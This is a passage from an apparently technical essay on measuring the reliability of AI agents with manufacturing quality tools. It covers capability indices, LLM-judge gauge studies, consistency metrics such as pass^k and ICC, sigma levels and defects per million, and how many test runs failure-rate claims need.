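Albertini and colleagues presented the results to four practitioners, two responsible for the systems and two unconnected with them. All four strongly agreed that bootstrapping was suitable, called the approach useful and said they intended to adopt it. Three strongly agreed that the index was suitable for deployment decisions, and the fourth, a research engineer, agreed in part. He asked whether another metric was worth introducing when the success rate was far from the limit and the decision was obvious. He also doubted that anyone could set a limit for very abstract problems.

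The other doubts were about scope. The machine learning engineer from the oil and gas company thought that a fraud test might need more frauds than a representative sample contains. The data scientist from the payments company said that the index needs a single metric that captures everything the business cares about. Albertini and colleagues replied that a team can compute several indices and look at the lowest. That would miss some failures, because if three independent requirements each fail in 1% of runs, about 3% of runs fail at least one. Albertini and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have been inclined to agree, because the researchers had explained the method to them just before the interviews. None of the doubts in the paper concerns sample size.

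The width of a confidence interval is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, so the index grows with √n even if the system stays the same. The table scales the published cargo result to other sample sizes.

| Images | Correct | Success rate | Approximate index | Verdict on the paper's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 83.3% | 0.95 | Unacceptable |
| 42 | 35 | 83.3% | 1.12 | Just above the minimum |
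| 168 | 140 | 83.3% | 2.2 | Excellent |
| 4,200 | 3,500 | 83.3% | 11 | Excellent |

A supplier can therefore raise the index by collecting more photographs instead of improving the system. The fraud detector's index also rises with sample size. The paper's table lists 9,033 frauds, but the published interval is about as wide as 1,100 frauds would give, perhaps because the bootstrap used a smaller sample. Using all 9,033 would give an index of about 5.6.

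The estimate of an ordinary Cpk settles down as the sample grows and doesn't tend to rise without limit. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) explains that the variance of the sample mean, σ²/n, shrinks with more data, but the sample standard deviation estimates σ, a fixed property of the process. More data only make that estimate more precise. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) approximates its relative error as 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is about 11% with 42 parts and 5.5% with 168.

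The two indices also differ in what their limits apply to, which is each shaft in a factory but an average over many images in the cargo case. There, an index above 1 means only that the lower end of the 95% interval lies above the 70% limit. A buyer who read 1.12 as a factory Cpk with one limit would expect about 390 defects per million, but the cargo system gets about 167,000 images per million wrong. The same buyer would expect the fraud detector, with an index of 1.98, to make about one miss in 700 million, but it makes about 9,100 per million.

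The index also does not measure run-to-run consistency. Bootstrapping reuses stored results without running the system again, so the interval reflects which images happened to be in the test set. A system that always gives the same answer for the same image gets the same index as one whose answers vary, if both got 35 of 42 right.

The index measures confidence that the average success rate exceeds a limit. This is more informative than quoting 83% with no indication of uncertainty, but the interval is clearer. A customer who sees "71% to 93%, required 70%" can judge the performance and the size of the test separately, while a single ratio combines them.

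One could have calculated something closer to a conventional Cpk for the cargo system, since it produces an area in square metres and the expert set two limits for each image. Dividing each error by half the width of that image's acceptable range would give every image limits of −1 and +1, and one could then compute the mean and σ of the scaled errors. These would show whether the failures were near misses or gross errors, which scoring each image only as right or wrong does not show.

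### The judge as a gauge

A micrometer also has an error. If that error is independent of the variation in the shafts, the variances add, as Baudin explains, and the engineer observes a σ of √(σp² + σm²), where σp is the standard deviation of the process and σm is that of the micrometer's error. For the shafts in the first section, σp is 0.015 mm and Cp is 1.33. A micrometer with a σm of 0.005 mm lowers the measured Cp only to 1.26, but one with a σm of 0.015 mm lowers it to 0.94, so the engineer would reject a capable lathe.

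Factories check for this with a gauge study, in which several operators measure the same parts several times. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, including procedure, operator and instrument. Reproducibility is the agreement when the location, operator or instrument changes. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) reprints both definitions from the international vocabulary of metrology and applies them to language technology.

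For some agent tasks, the gauge can be a simple script that checks the database to see whether the agent refunded order 417 and gives the same answer every time. No script can decide whether a reply to an angry customer was accurate and polite, so testers often give such questions to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another system's output. An LLM judge varies between calls for the same reasons an agent does.

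Judge errors limit the success rates that anyone can verify. Suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of runs and the judge gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, on successful and failed runs alike. The judge passes 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1% of runs. The recorded failure rate is then 5.9% instead of 1%, and more runs would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. Judge errors can also inflate the success rate. If the judge passes every successful run and half of the failed ones, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs appears to succeed in 95%.

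The judge's errors can also make a consistent agent look inconsistent. If an agent gives the identical correct reply in every run and the judge errs at random in 5% of its verdicts, two verdicts on that reply disagree 9.5% of the time. To separate the judge's variation from the agent's, a tester has to grade the same saved run more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) says more generally that a design with a single score per combination of system, task and judge "cannot compute its own noise floor", and it uses three scores per combination.

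*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes a small gauge study of this kind, in which a judge decided twice whether each of 200 pieces of reasoning contained a false premise. The two verdicts agreed in 184 cases (92%), but the rarer verdict was less stable. Of the 45 cases in which the judge first found no false premise, 12 changed on the second pass, compared with 4 of the 155 in which it first found one. Failures are the rare verdict for a reliable agent, so high overall agreement could hide unstable verdicts on most of them.

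Whether a judge is precise enough depends on the tolerance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated each judged metric ten times on 200 cases per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the gap between neighbours in the ranking, so *MÖVE* advises comparing models in broad tiers.

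*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) expresses a judge's quality as the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance is measurement error. If that share applied to the scores of an agent's runs, the observed σ would be about 20% too large, and a true Cp of 1.33 would appear as 1.12.

Evaluations with LLM judges also vary from day to day. Scale AI, a company that builds and evaluates agents for businesses, found in internal tests that the results of identical evaluations of a student assistant chatbot could change by as much as 10–15% overnight, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as judges. Scale wanted to detect improvements of about 5% from single changes to an agent, which are too small to detect reliably amid this much variation. It attributes the variation to providers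 repeatedly altering their models and to the mix of other customers' requests on a shared server.

Scale's remedy is to combine the verdicts of three judges whose prompts are worded differently but have the same meaning. Scale says this reduced the variance by at least half. If it means variance in the statistical sense, halving it shrinks the typical movement by only about 30%, from 10–15% to 7–11%, which is still more than the 5% that Scale wanted to detect. Averaging three judges with independent errors would cut the variance by two thirds. Averaging would not reduce an error that all three share, and if a provider alters the model that all three use, their verdicts may well move together.

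A judge's results can differ from one day to the next even if nothing changed overnight. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions, then sent byte-identical requests a day later, both times at temperature zero. They had required 99% of the rankings to match, but only 78% did. At first they attributed this to overnight changes at the provider. But when they repeated the requests both within and across days, the median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Nearly all of the disagreement on the days they sampled was therefore random variation between runs.

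Four other providers were no better, with median agreement between 74% and 88%. Running a model on a self-hosted server, with arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, helped only while the server had little traffic. Under load, disagreement rose more than eightfold. Thinking Machines Lab had a better result with similar routines, obtaining identical answers.

The 78% figure partly reflects a strict criterion, which counts one swap of two neighbours among ten candidates as a disagreement. Many candidates were also nearly tied, which Zhu and Zhang acknowledge made their tasks a worst case. The top choice matched in 95% of the repeats, and the order of any two candidates matched in 98.6%. Zhu and Zhang advise choosing a measure that fits the decision before seeing the data. For an agent certificate, the measure would normally be the pass-or-fail verdict on a single run.

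More calls to the judge don't always help. In a simulation based on an earlier ranking test, Zhu and Zhang tried designs with up to 748,000 calls, and none met the required stability in any of 500 repetitions, because the differences between candidates were far smaller than the noise. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls would have exposed the problem before they set their thresholds. Car makers have long used a standard manual for gauge studies, but Zhu and Zhang found no earlier case of anyone applying that discipline to a threshold for an LLM evaluation.

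A repeatable judge may still be wrong. Megahed and colleagues had each of their 14 models label the same 1,350 news articles as good or bad for the company's share price, five times each at temperature zero. Most models gave the same label all five times for about 90% or more of the articles, although the smallest DeepSeek model did so for only 76%. Agreement with the labels of a commercial news service was lower, between 76% and 88%. All the models did about as well as chance at predicting how the shares moved the next day. A buyer who saw only the repeatability figures would have overestimated the models' ability to do this task.

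Such figures also depend on how invalid answers are counted. About 2.4% of the labels were neither "positive" nor "negative", mostly from the cheaper models. Megahed and colleagues computed agreement both with and without them. If a model returns three invalid labels and two positive ones, agreement is 40% if the invalid labels stay in the total and 100% if they are left out. A certificate would have to state how invalid labels were counted.

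Replacing the judge amounts to replacing the measuring instrument. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a language model that extracts data from documents as a measurement system. They distinguish its correctness, its repeatability, and the reproducibility of its results with a different model. They gave two OpenAI models identical instructions for classifying 125 research papers, and the models chose the same main label for 74% to 98% of the papers, depending on the question.

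Their remedy resembles factory inspection. A small model classifies each paper, a model from another provider independently checks the main labels, and a larger model settles disagreements. The first two models agreed on 82% of the single-label questions. The larger model read only about a third of the relevant papers, which kept the cost to roughly a fifth of using it for everything. The combined system passed all 17 checks the researchers built from corrections by the papers' authors, while each language model alone failed one. The models come from more than one provider, unlike Scale's three judges.

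Some disagreements come from the specification rather than the gauge. In the same work, four people graded data that a language model had extracted from vehicle recall notices. One notice named the makes Peterbilt and Kenworth but no specific models, and the language model left the vehicle-model field empty. Three graders marked this as incorrect and the fourth as mostly correct. Salva and Taguelmimt met the same problem with an instruction to check that the word "Course" appears four times. Some models read this as exactly four and others as at least four, and the same model could switch readings between runs. A better judge cannot settle such cases until the customer decides what counts as a pass.

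Megahed and colleagues recommend recording which model produced each result and rechecking a sample of old documents whenever the model changes. Similarly, a tester of agents can save a set of runs and have the judge grade them again at intervals. If the agent's success rate falls and the verdicts on the saved runs also become harsher, the judge has probably changed. If those verdicts stay the same, the cause lies with the agent or its tasks.

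## Consistency between runs and the rate of success

Suppose the judge makes no errors, so every run is correctly marked pass or fail. Premise 2 requires an index calculated from those results to measure how well repeated runs agree. An index based on the overall success rate can't do this, because agents with the same success rate can differ completely in consistency.

### Two agents that fail one run in ten

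Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. In a large test on randomly chosen tasks, both fail in 10% of runs. That is 100,000 defects per million opportunities (DPMO), or a sigma level of about 2.8 using the conversion in the next section. The Borges and Ho index is 0.55 for both.

The agents differ in pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If runs are independent, A's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, because it has a 90% chance of success in each run. B's is 0.90, because it succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks and fails every time on the rest.

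A customer who sends each task only once can't tell A from B. If tasks recur, the customer can learn which requests B gets wrong and give those to a person, whereas any request to A may fail. Detecting each failure and running the task once more cuts A's failure rate from 10% to 1% but leaves B's at 10%. B is also more exposed to a change in the customer's requests. If the share of tasks it can't do rises from 10% to 20%, its success rate drops to 80%, while A's stays at 90%.

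Real agents fall between the two. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) notes that GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 60% and a pass^8 of 25% on τ-bench, a simulation in which agents handle customer service requests. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would have had a pass^8 below 2%, and one whose result on each task never varied would have stayed at 60%.

### Variance between tasks and within tasks

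Let p be the agent's probability of success on one task, and p̄ the average of p over all tasks. The outcomes of repeated runs on one task have a variance of p(1 − p), as shown in the previous section. The average of p(1 − p) over tasks is the within-task variance, which measures how much repeated runs of the same task differ. The variance of p across tasks is the between-task variance, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent.

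within = mean of p(1 − p) = p̄ − mean of p²

between = mean of p² − p̄²

within + between = p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄)

At a given overall success rate, the split depends only on the mean of p², which cancels in the sum. The total variance, and any index calculated from it, therefore depends only on the overall success rate.

The table adds an agent C, which succeeds with probability 0.95 on 80% of tasks and 0.70 on the rest. Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average rate of disagreement is twice the within-task variance.

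| Agent | Success rate | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks | Two runs disagree | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 18% | 0.43 |
| C | 90% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 16% | 0.54 |
| B | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0% | 0.90 |

Salva and Taguelmimt's consistency score, 1 − 2σ, is 0.40 for all three agents, although B never contradicts itself.

The result of the previous section's check on daily success rates also depends on whether the tester reuses tasks. If the tester gives the agents 100 new random tasks each day, the daily rates of both A and B have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the tester repeats the same 100 tasks, A's rate still has that standard deviation, but B's rate stays the same every day.

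Measured quantities have the same problem. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take 20 seconds on average and half take 50, with a σ of 2 seconds between runs of the same task, and the customer's limit is 60 seconds. The pooled mean is 35 and the pooled σ is 15.1, so the pooled Cpk is 25/45.4, or 0.55, which on a normal curve implies that about 5% of runs are late. The Cpk for the long tasks alone is 10/6, or 1.67, and if run times for each kind of task are normal, only about one run in seven million is late. Here a tester can get a meaningful Cpk by calculating it separately for each kind of task, as a factory does for each part number.

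A test that runs each task once can't separate between-task variance from within-task variance, but it is the best use of a fixed number of runs for measuring accuracy. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, gives a formula that shows why. The variance of the measured success rate is the between-task variance divided by the number of tasks, plus the within-task variance divided by the total number of runs. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 400 runs on ten tasks. Measuring consistency requires at least two runs per task, and preferably many more, so a fixed number of runs covers fewer tasks and measures accuracy less precisely.

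### Outcomes, steps and costs

Rabanser and colleagues score outcome, trajectory and resource consistency between 0 and 1. Outcome consistency depends on whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail.

Trajectory consistency has two parts. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The second compares the sequence of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and issues the refund in one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order in the next. The actions are the same, so the first part is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two substitutions, and each list has three actions, so the second part is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

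Rabanser and colleagues score resource consistency by dividing the standard deviation of each resource, such as time or cost, by its mean, averaging these ratios, and taking the exponential of minus the average. If each standard deviation is 25% of its mean, the score is 0.78. In their example of inconsistency, an agent given the same request twice uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls in one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls in the other.

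The February 2026 version of the work covered 14 models on τ-bench and GAIA, with five runs of each task. GAIA's questions require web browsing, calculation and work with files. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen steadily over successive models, while reliability, including consistency, had improved much less. The final version covers 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reaches the same conclusion.

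The February formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave the same score to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times out of five. It divided the sample variance of a task's K results by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted the ratio from 1. For pass-or-fail results, a sample variance with K − 1 in the denominator always equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1), so every task with mixed results scored 1 − K/(K − 1), or −1/(K − 1). With five runs that is −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Tasks with unanimous results scored 1, so the average score was the share of unanimous tasks.

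An older leaderboard, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, appears to use this formula. It covers 26 tasks, and the outcome score of each of the 13 agents matches a whole number of tasks divided by 26. The highest, 0.77, is 20/26 rounded. The share of tasks on which all runs agree also shrinks as the tester adds runs. For agent A, it would be 59% with five runs and 35% with ten.

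The corrected score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², which equals 1 minus four times the variance of its results. Four successes in five now score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which credits four readers with finding the mistake, attributes it to the K − 1 in the sample variance. Changing only the K − 1 would not have fixed the formula, because the variance would then equal the denominator and every task with both successes and failures would still score 0. The correction works because it also replaces the denominator with 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have.

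The new score still depends somewhat on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average, because small samples often split unevenly by chance. Agent A would score 0.71 with five runs per task, instead of 0.64.

The score also depends on accuracy. At a success rate of p̄, the long-run score can't fall below (2p̄ − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% but 0 at 50%. The tracker's figures from late November 2026 show the expected pattern.

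| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 74.6% to 80.0% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| 27.6% to 71.1% | 10 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 16.7% | 1 | 0.80 |

The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, because it fails most tasks nearly every time. So some of the improvement in the most accurate agents' consistency scores is a by-product of their accuracy. Because of this, and because the two scores have different scales, it is hard to say exactly how far consistency lags behind accuracy. But even the best agents give mixed results on some tasks. With five runs per task, an outcome score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task disagree about 8% of the time.

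The agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order. Scores on Princeton's tracker range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Resource consistency ranges from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 21% to 39% of the mean.

Scores also vary by type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a single figure would mislead a buyer whose tasks resemble only one of them. Both benchmarks are fairly small (165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench tasks), and Rabanser and colleagues used only one set of surrounding software for each. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings customers use.

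### Pairwise agreement and intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on each question, which gives a much better estimate of the within-task variance than five runs can. They used GAIA and FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can find and combine facts from several documents. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the between-task variance divided by the total variance. It is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B.

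The table shows four of their results, all for models with web search. The last column follows from the published ICC and between-task variance.

| Test | Model | Success rate | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

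On FRAMES, GPT-5 is more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent by either measure. This is good evidence that a more accurate agent is not necessarily more consistent, although it comes from only 50 questions.

On the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o because its ICC is double, yet two GPT-5 runs disagree about twice as often as two GPT-4o runs. GPT-4o fails almost every question, so its runs usually agree. But its success rate differs so little between questions that even a small variance within questions is most of the total, which makes its ICC low. A tester could also raise an agent's ICC without changing the agent, by adding some trivially easy questions to a hard test. The ICC comes from fields such as psychometrics, where researchers want to detect differences between subjects. The rate of disagreement is a more direct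 measure for a customer who wants to know whether a second run would give the same result.

Estimating the ICC also takes many runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, because chance differences between small samples look like differences between tasks. Some of the measured inconsistency may come from the test itself, since Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure and did not check whether their LLM judge gave the same verdict twice.

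In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) start by scoring how similar the outputs are for each pair of runs on a task. They average the scores over all pairs (a U-statistic), then over tasks. For pass-or-fail results, the score is 1 if two runs agree and 0 otherwise, so A gets 0.82 and B gets 1. For text, the score can measure similarity of meaning, so that differently worded but equivalent answers count as the same.

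The proposed significance test checks the hypothesis that an agent is perfectly consistent. For pass-or-fail results this test adds little, since a single disagreement between runs refutes the hypothesis. A customer would need to test whether agreement exceeds some threshold, such as 95%. The theory also assumes that all tasks share the same level of consistency. Agent C's runs agree 90.5% of the time on its easier tasks and 58% on its harder ones, so the average of 84% doesn't represent either group.

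Most comparisons in their experiments are between an original task and an altered version, which tests robustness to changes more than consistency between identical runs. For example, switching a tool's format from JSON to XML cut Kimi-K2's accuracy to 0.1%, and the agreement score was only 0.345. But the agent was highly repeatable with XML, because it failed nearly every time.

### Harmless variation and repeated errors

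Customers don't always want identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and that an agent able to take several routes may cope better with obstacles. They let users leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score. Outcome consistency matters more in their example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs and denies the identical request in two, because customers in the same position would be treated differently.

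*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) investigates which kinds of variation do harm. Each of six models made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and booking a meeting. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments (the details passed to each tool). The wording of the final reply matched exactly in fewer than 5% of pairs of runs.

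Variation in the tool sequence was associated with failure. Model-task combinations with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success. These results are partly due to the grading, because a run had to use all the required tools to count as correct, while the grader checked only certain key arguments. A difference in arguments can be harmless, such as searching for "budget" instead of "Budget", or serious, such as refunding 400 dollars instead of 40, even when the tool sequence is identical.

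Ten runs also measure an individual task rather imprecisely. When Yagubyan split the runs into two halves, the sequence similarities from the two halves correlated at 0.66. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a longer test from that of a shorter one, gives a reliability of about 0.80 for all ten runs. About a fifth of the variance in these consistency scores would therefore be measurement error. Yagubyan recommends at least 30 runs.

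An agent can also repeat the same error. Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, and every question required facts from several documents. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same 81.5% chance of being right on every question, the majority answer of three runs would be right about 91% of the time. The majority answer was right 82.2% of the time, so most of the errors must have recurred on the same questions. In 61% of the cases where Claude's majority answer was wrong, Claude had used at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B.

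Some of these repeated errors were grading errors. On the hardest questions, when the agent behaved consistently, about 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct. For example, the grader rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". A grading rule that rejects a correct answer every time makes the agent look like B on that question.

Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for three of the models, which then answered 54–62% of the questions. About one in eight of their unanimous answers was still wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

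Outcome consistency, like Cp, can be high even when the results are unacceptable. A lathe with a small spread has a high Cp even if it makes every shaft too large, and an agent that fails every task has an outcome consistency of 1. Pass^k, like Cpk, also depends on whether the results are acceptable, so it would be 0 for that agent. But a pass^8 of 0.43 could come from agent A or from an agent that always succeeds on 43% of tasks and never on the others. A supplier who reports pass^8 therefore also needs to report the single-run success rate on the same tasks.

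## Sigma levels, defects per million and the runs needed to support them

A supplier can restate an agent's success rate as a sigma level, a measure familiar to buyers from manufacturing, but this adds no information beyond the failure rate. At the top of the scale, that rate is only a few failures per million, and premise 3 requires enough runs to show it.

### From a failure rate to a sigma level

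The sigma level was originally the distance from the process mean to the nearest limit, measured in standard deviations. For the shafts in the first section, σ is 0.015 mm and each limit lies 0.06 mm from the mean, which is four standard deviations, so the lathe is a four sigma process. About 32 shafts per million are too large. The convention assumes that the mean will move 1.5 standard deviations towards one of the limits over time. The distance to that limit is then 2.5 standard deviations, and 6,210 shafts per million fall beyond it.

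A result that is only pass or fail has no distance to a limit, so the conversion runs backwards from the failure rate p:

sigma level = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) + 1.5

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance on the normal curve, as in the Borges and Ho index. An agent that fails in 10% of runs has a sigma level of 1.28 + 1.5, or about 2.8. Multiplying p by a million gives the defects per million opportunities (DPMO).

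| Sigma level | Distance left after subtracting 1.5 | DPMO | DPMO if nothing is subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 66,807 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6,210 | 32 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 233 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 0.001 |

The six sigma rate of 3.4 defects per million is therefore the share of a normal curve beyond 4.5 standard deviations on one side. Without the shift, the rate is two per billion, counting both sides, according to an American Society for Quality definition reprinted in Quality Digest. Salva and Taguelmimt required their agents to reach a success rate of 93.32%, which corresponds to the three sigma row of this table.

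Standard sigma tables disagree slightly. Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, found sigma tables in 26 books on quality, 19 of which left out the defects beyond the farther specification limit. A two sigma process has 308,770 DPMO counting those defects and 308,537 without them. The one-sided formula, which omits them, suits agents graded pass or fail because they can fail in only one direction. From three sigma upwards the difference is negligible.

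Converting a counted failure rate into a sigma level doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed, because it only expresses the same rate on a different scale. Calculating a sigma level from a measured mean and spread does make that assumption, as Cpk does. According to an article in Quality Digest, a centred "Six Sigma" process can produce 580 defects per million if its measurements are not normal.

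### The added 1.5

There are differing accounts of where the 1.5 came from. Weltman and Swink credit Bill Smith and a team of managers at Motorola, who assumed that a process could drift by up to 1.5 standard deviations and still count as six sigma. Rip Stauffer, in a reader's comment in Quality Digest, traces it to Mikel Harry, who helped to develop Six Sigma at Motorola. Stauffer says Harry used it as a design margin, telling engineers to simulate a product with every critical component 1.5 standard deviations off in the worst direction to see whether the product would still work. Stauffer considers that sensible, but he calls it absurd to turn the margin into a claim that a shift of that size could go undetected through a million parts.

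Harry later defended the 1.5 figure on iSixSigma, a website for quality practitioners, writing that random sampling error alone could account for it. On this view, the 1.5 adjusts the result of a short study to estimate long-run performance. But sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so no single constant can be right for samples of both 30 and 3,000 parts.

In 2002 Davis Bothe offered a justification for the 1.5σ margin based on control charts. Factories often chart the averages of subgroups of four parts. An average of four has a standard deviation of σ/2, so the control limits lie 1.5σ from the centre line. If the process mean shifts by exactly 1.5σ, the subgroup averages scatter around the control limit, and each has an even chance of raising an alarm. Smaller shifts are harder to catch, so a margin of 1.5σ covers the shifts that such a chart could easily miss. However, the margin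 depends on the subgroup size, and would be 1.0σ for subgroups of nine. The chance of the chart missing a 1.5σ shift in ten subgroups in a row is also less than one in a thousand.

George Box and Alberto Luceño argued in 1999 that any process naturally drifts. In *George Box and the 1.5-Sigma Shift*, a post on a quality forum, Wynne accepted their mathematics but objected that they had caricatured statistical process control and misused the second law of thermodynamics. Wheeler dismissed the 1.5-sigma shift as "goofy" because the figure is arbitrary.

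None of these arguments applies to an agent without new evidence. By convention, the counted DPMO describes long-run performance, and adding 1.5 to the corresponding sigma level gives the better performance that the process would show in a short study. A supplier who counts failures over one afternoon already has a short-term rate, so adding 1.5 to its sigma level would correct for drift that has not yet had time to happen.

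Anyone who accepts the 1.5-sigma shift would subtract it from the result of such a test to estimate long-term performance. An agent that fails in 1% of runs during an afternoon of testing is 2.33 standard deviations from the limit on the normal curve. Subtracting 1.5 leaves 0.83, which corresponds to a long-term failure rate of about 20%.

The size of the shift is something a supplier could measure, by comparing the failure rate in the original test with the rate over the following year:

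shift = Φ⁻¹(1 − short-term rate) − Φ⁻¹(1 − long-term rate)

If the agent's failure rate rises from 1% in the test to 2% over the year, the sigma level shifts by 2.33 − 2.05, or about 0.3. A record of such comparisons for similar agents could justify some allowance, though there is no reason to expect it to be 1.5. Until such a record exists, it is more honest to report the plain failure rate with the dates of the test.

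### What counts as an opportunity

DPMO depends on the number of opportunities for a defect in each unit:

DPMO = 1,000,000 × defects / (units × opportunities per unit)

Whoever reports defects per million opportunities chooses what counts as an opportunity. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of runs, with one fatal error in each failed run. An average run has 20 steps, including 8 tool calls, and the model writes 5,000 tokens.

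| Opportunity | Number per run | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | 50,000 | 3.1 |
| Tool call | 8 | 6,250 | 4.0 |
| Step | 20 | 2,500 | 4.3 |
| Token | 5,000 | 10 | 5.8 |

The customer gets one bad refund in twenty whichever row the supplier reports. The tool-call row assumes that every fatal error happens in a tool call. The sigma level also rises if the agent takes more steps to do the same work. With 40 steps and the same failure rate, the agent's DPMO per step falls to 1,250 and its sigma level rises to 4.5.

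Philip Crosby, a writer on quality, raised a similar objection about microchips. A chip has millions of circuits, so at 3.4 defects per million circuits, nearly every chip would have at least one defect.

Counting defects by step can help a developer find the weak part of an agent, but the counts need careful interpretation because steps are less interchangeable than solder joints on a circuit board. An agent may recover from a failed database lookup by trying again, while misreading the customer's request in the first step can spoil everything that follows. For a certificate, the natural opportunity to count is the complete run, since that is what the customer receives.

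### How many runs without a failure

If each run fails with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough runs to push this probability down to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p. If a run fails, the tester can continue, but will need more runs in total.

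| Claim | Failure rate per million | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 66,807 | 44 | 70 |
| 4 sigma | 6,210 | 481 | 763 |
| 5 sigma | 233 | 12,900 | 20,400 |
| 6 sigma | 3.4 | 881,000 | 1,395,000 |

A hundred runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the agent's failure rate is below 3%, which corresponds to about 3.4 sigma.

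The test would also probably fail an agent that only just meets the claim. An agent that fails at exactly 3.4 per million has only a one in twenty chance of completing 881,000 runs without a failure. To pass nine times in ten, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than claimed. If each run takes a minute and the tester can do 100 at once, the test takes six days, and the configuration has to stay the same throughout.

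The formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Drawing each task at random from the customer's real work comes close to meeting the second condition, because every run then has the average failure rate, but repeating a few tasks many times doesn't. Suppose an agent completes ten tasks 50 times each without a failure. If its results vary at random within every task, those 500 runs support a claim of four sigma. If it always gets the same result on the same task, as agent B did in the previous section, the 500 runs amount to ten observations, and the failure rate over all tasks could be as high as 26%.

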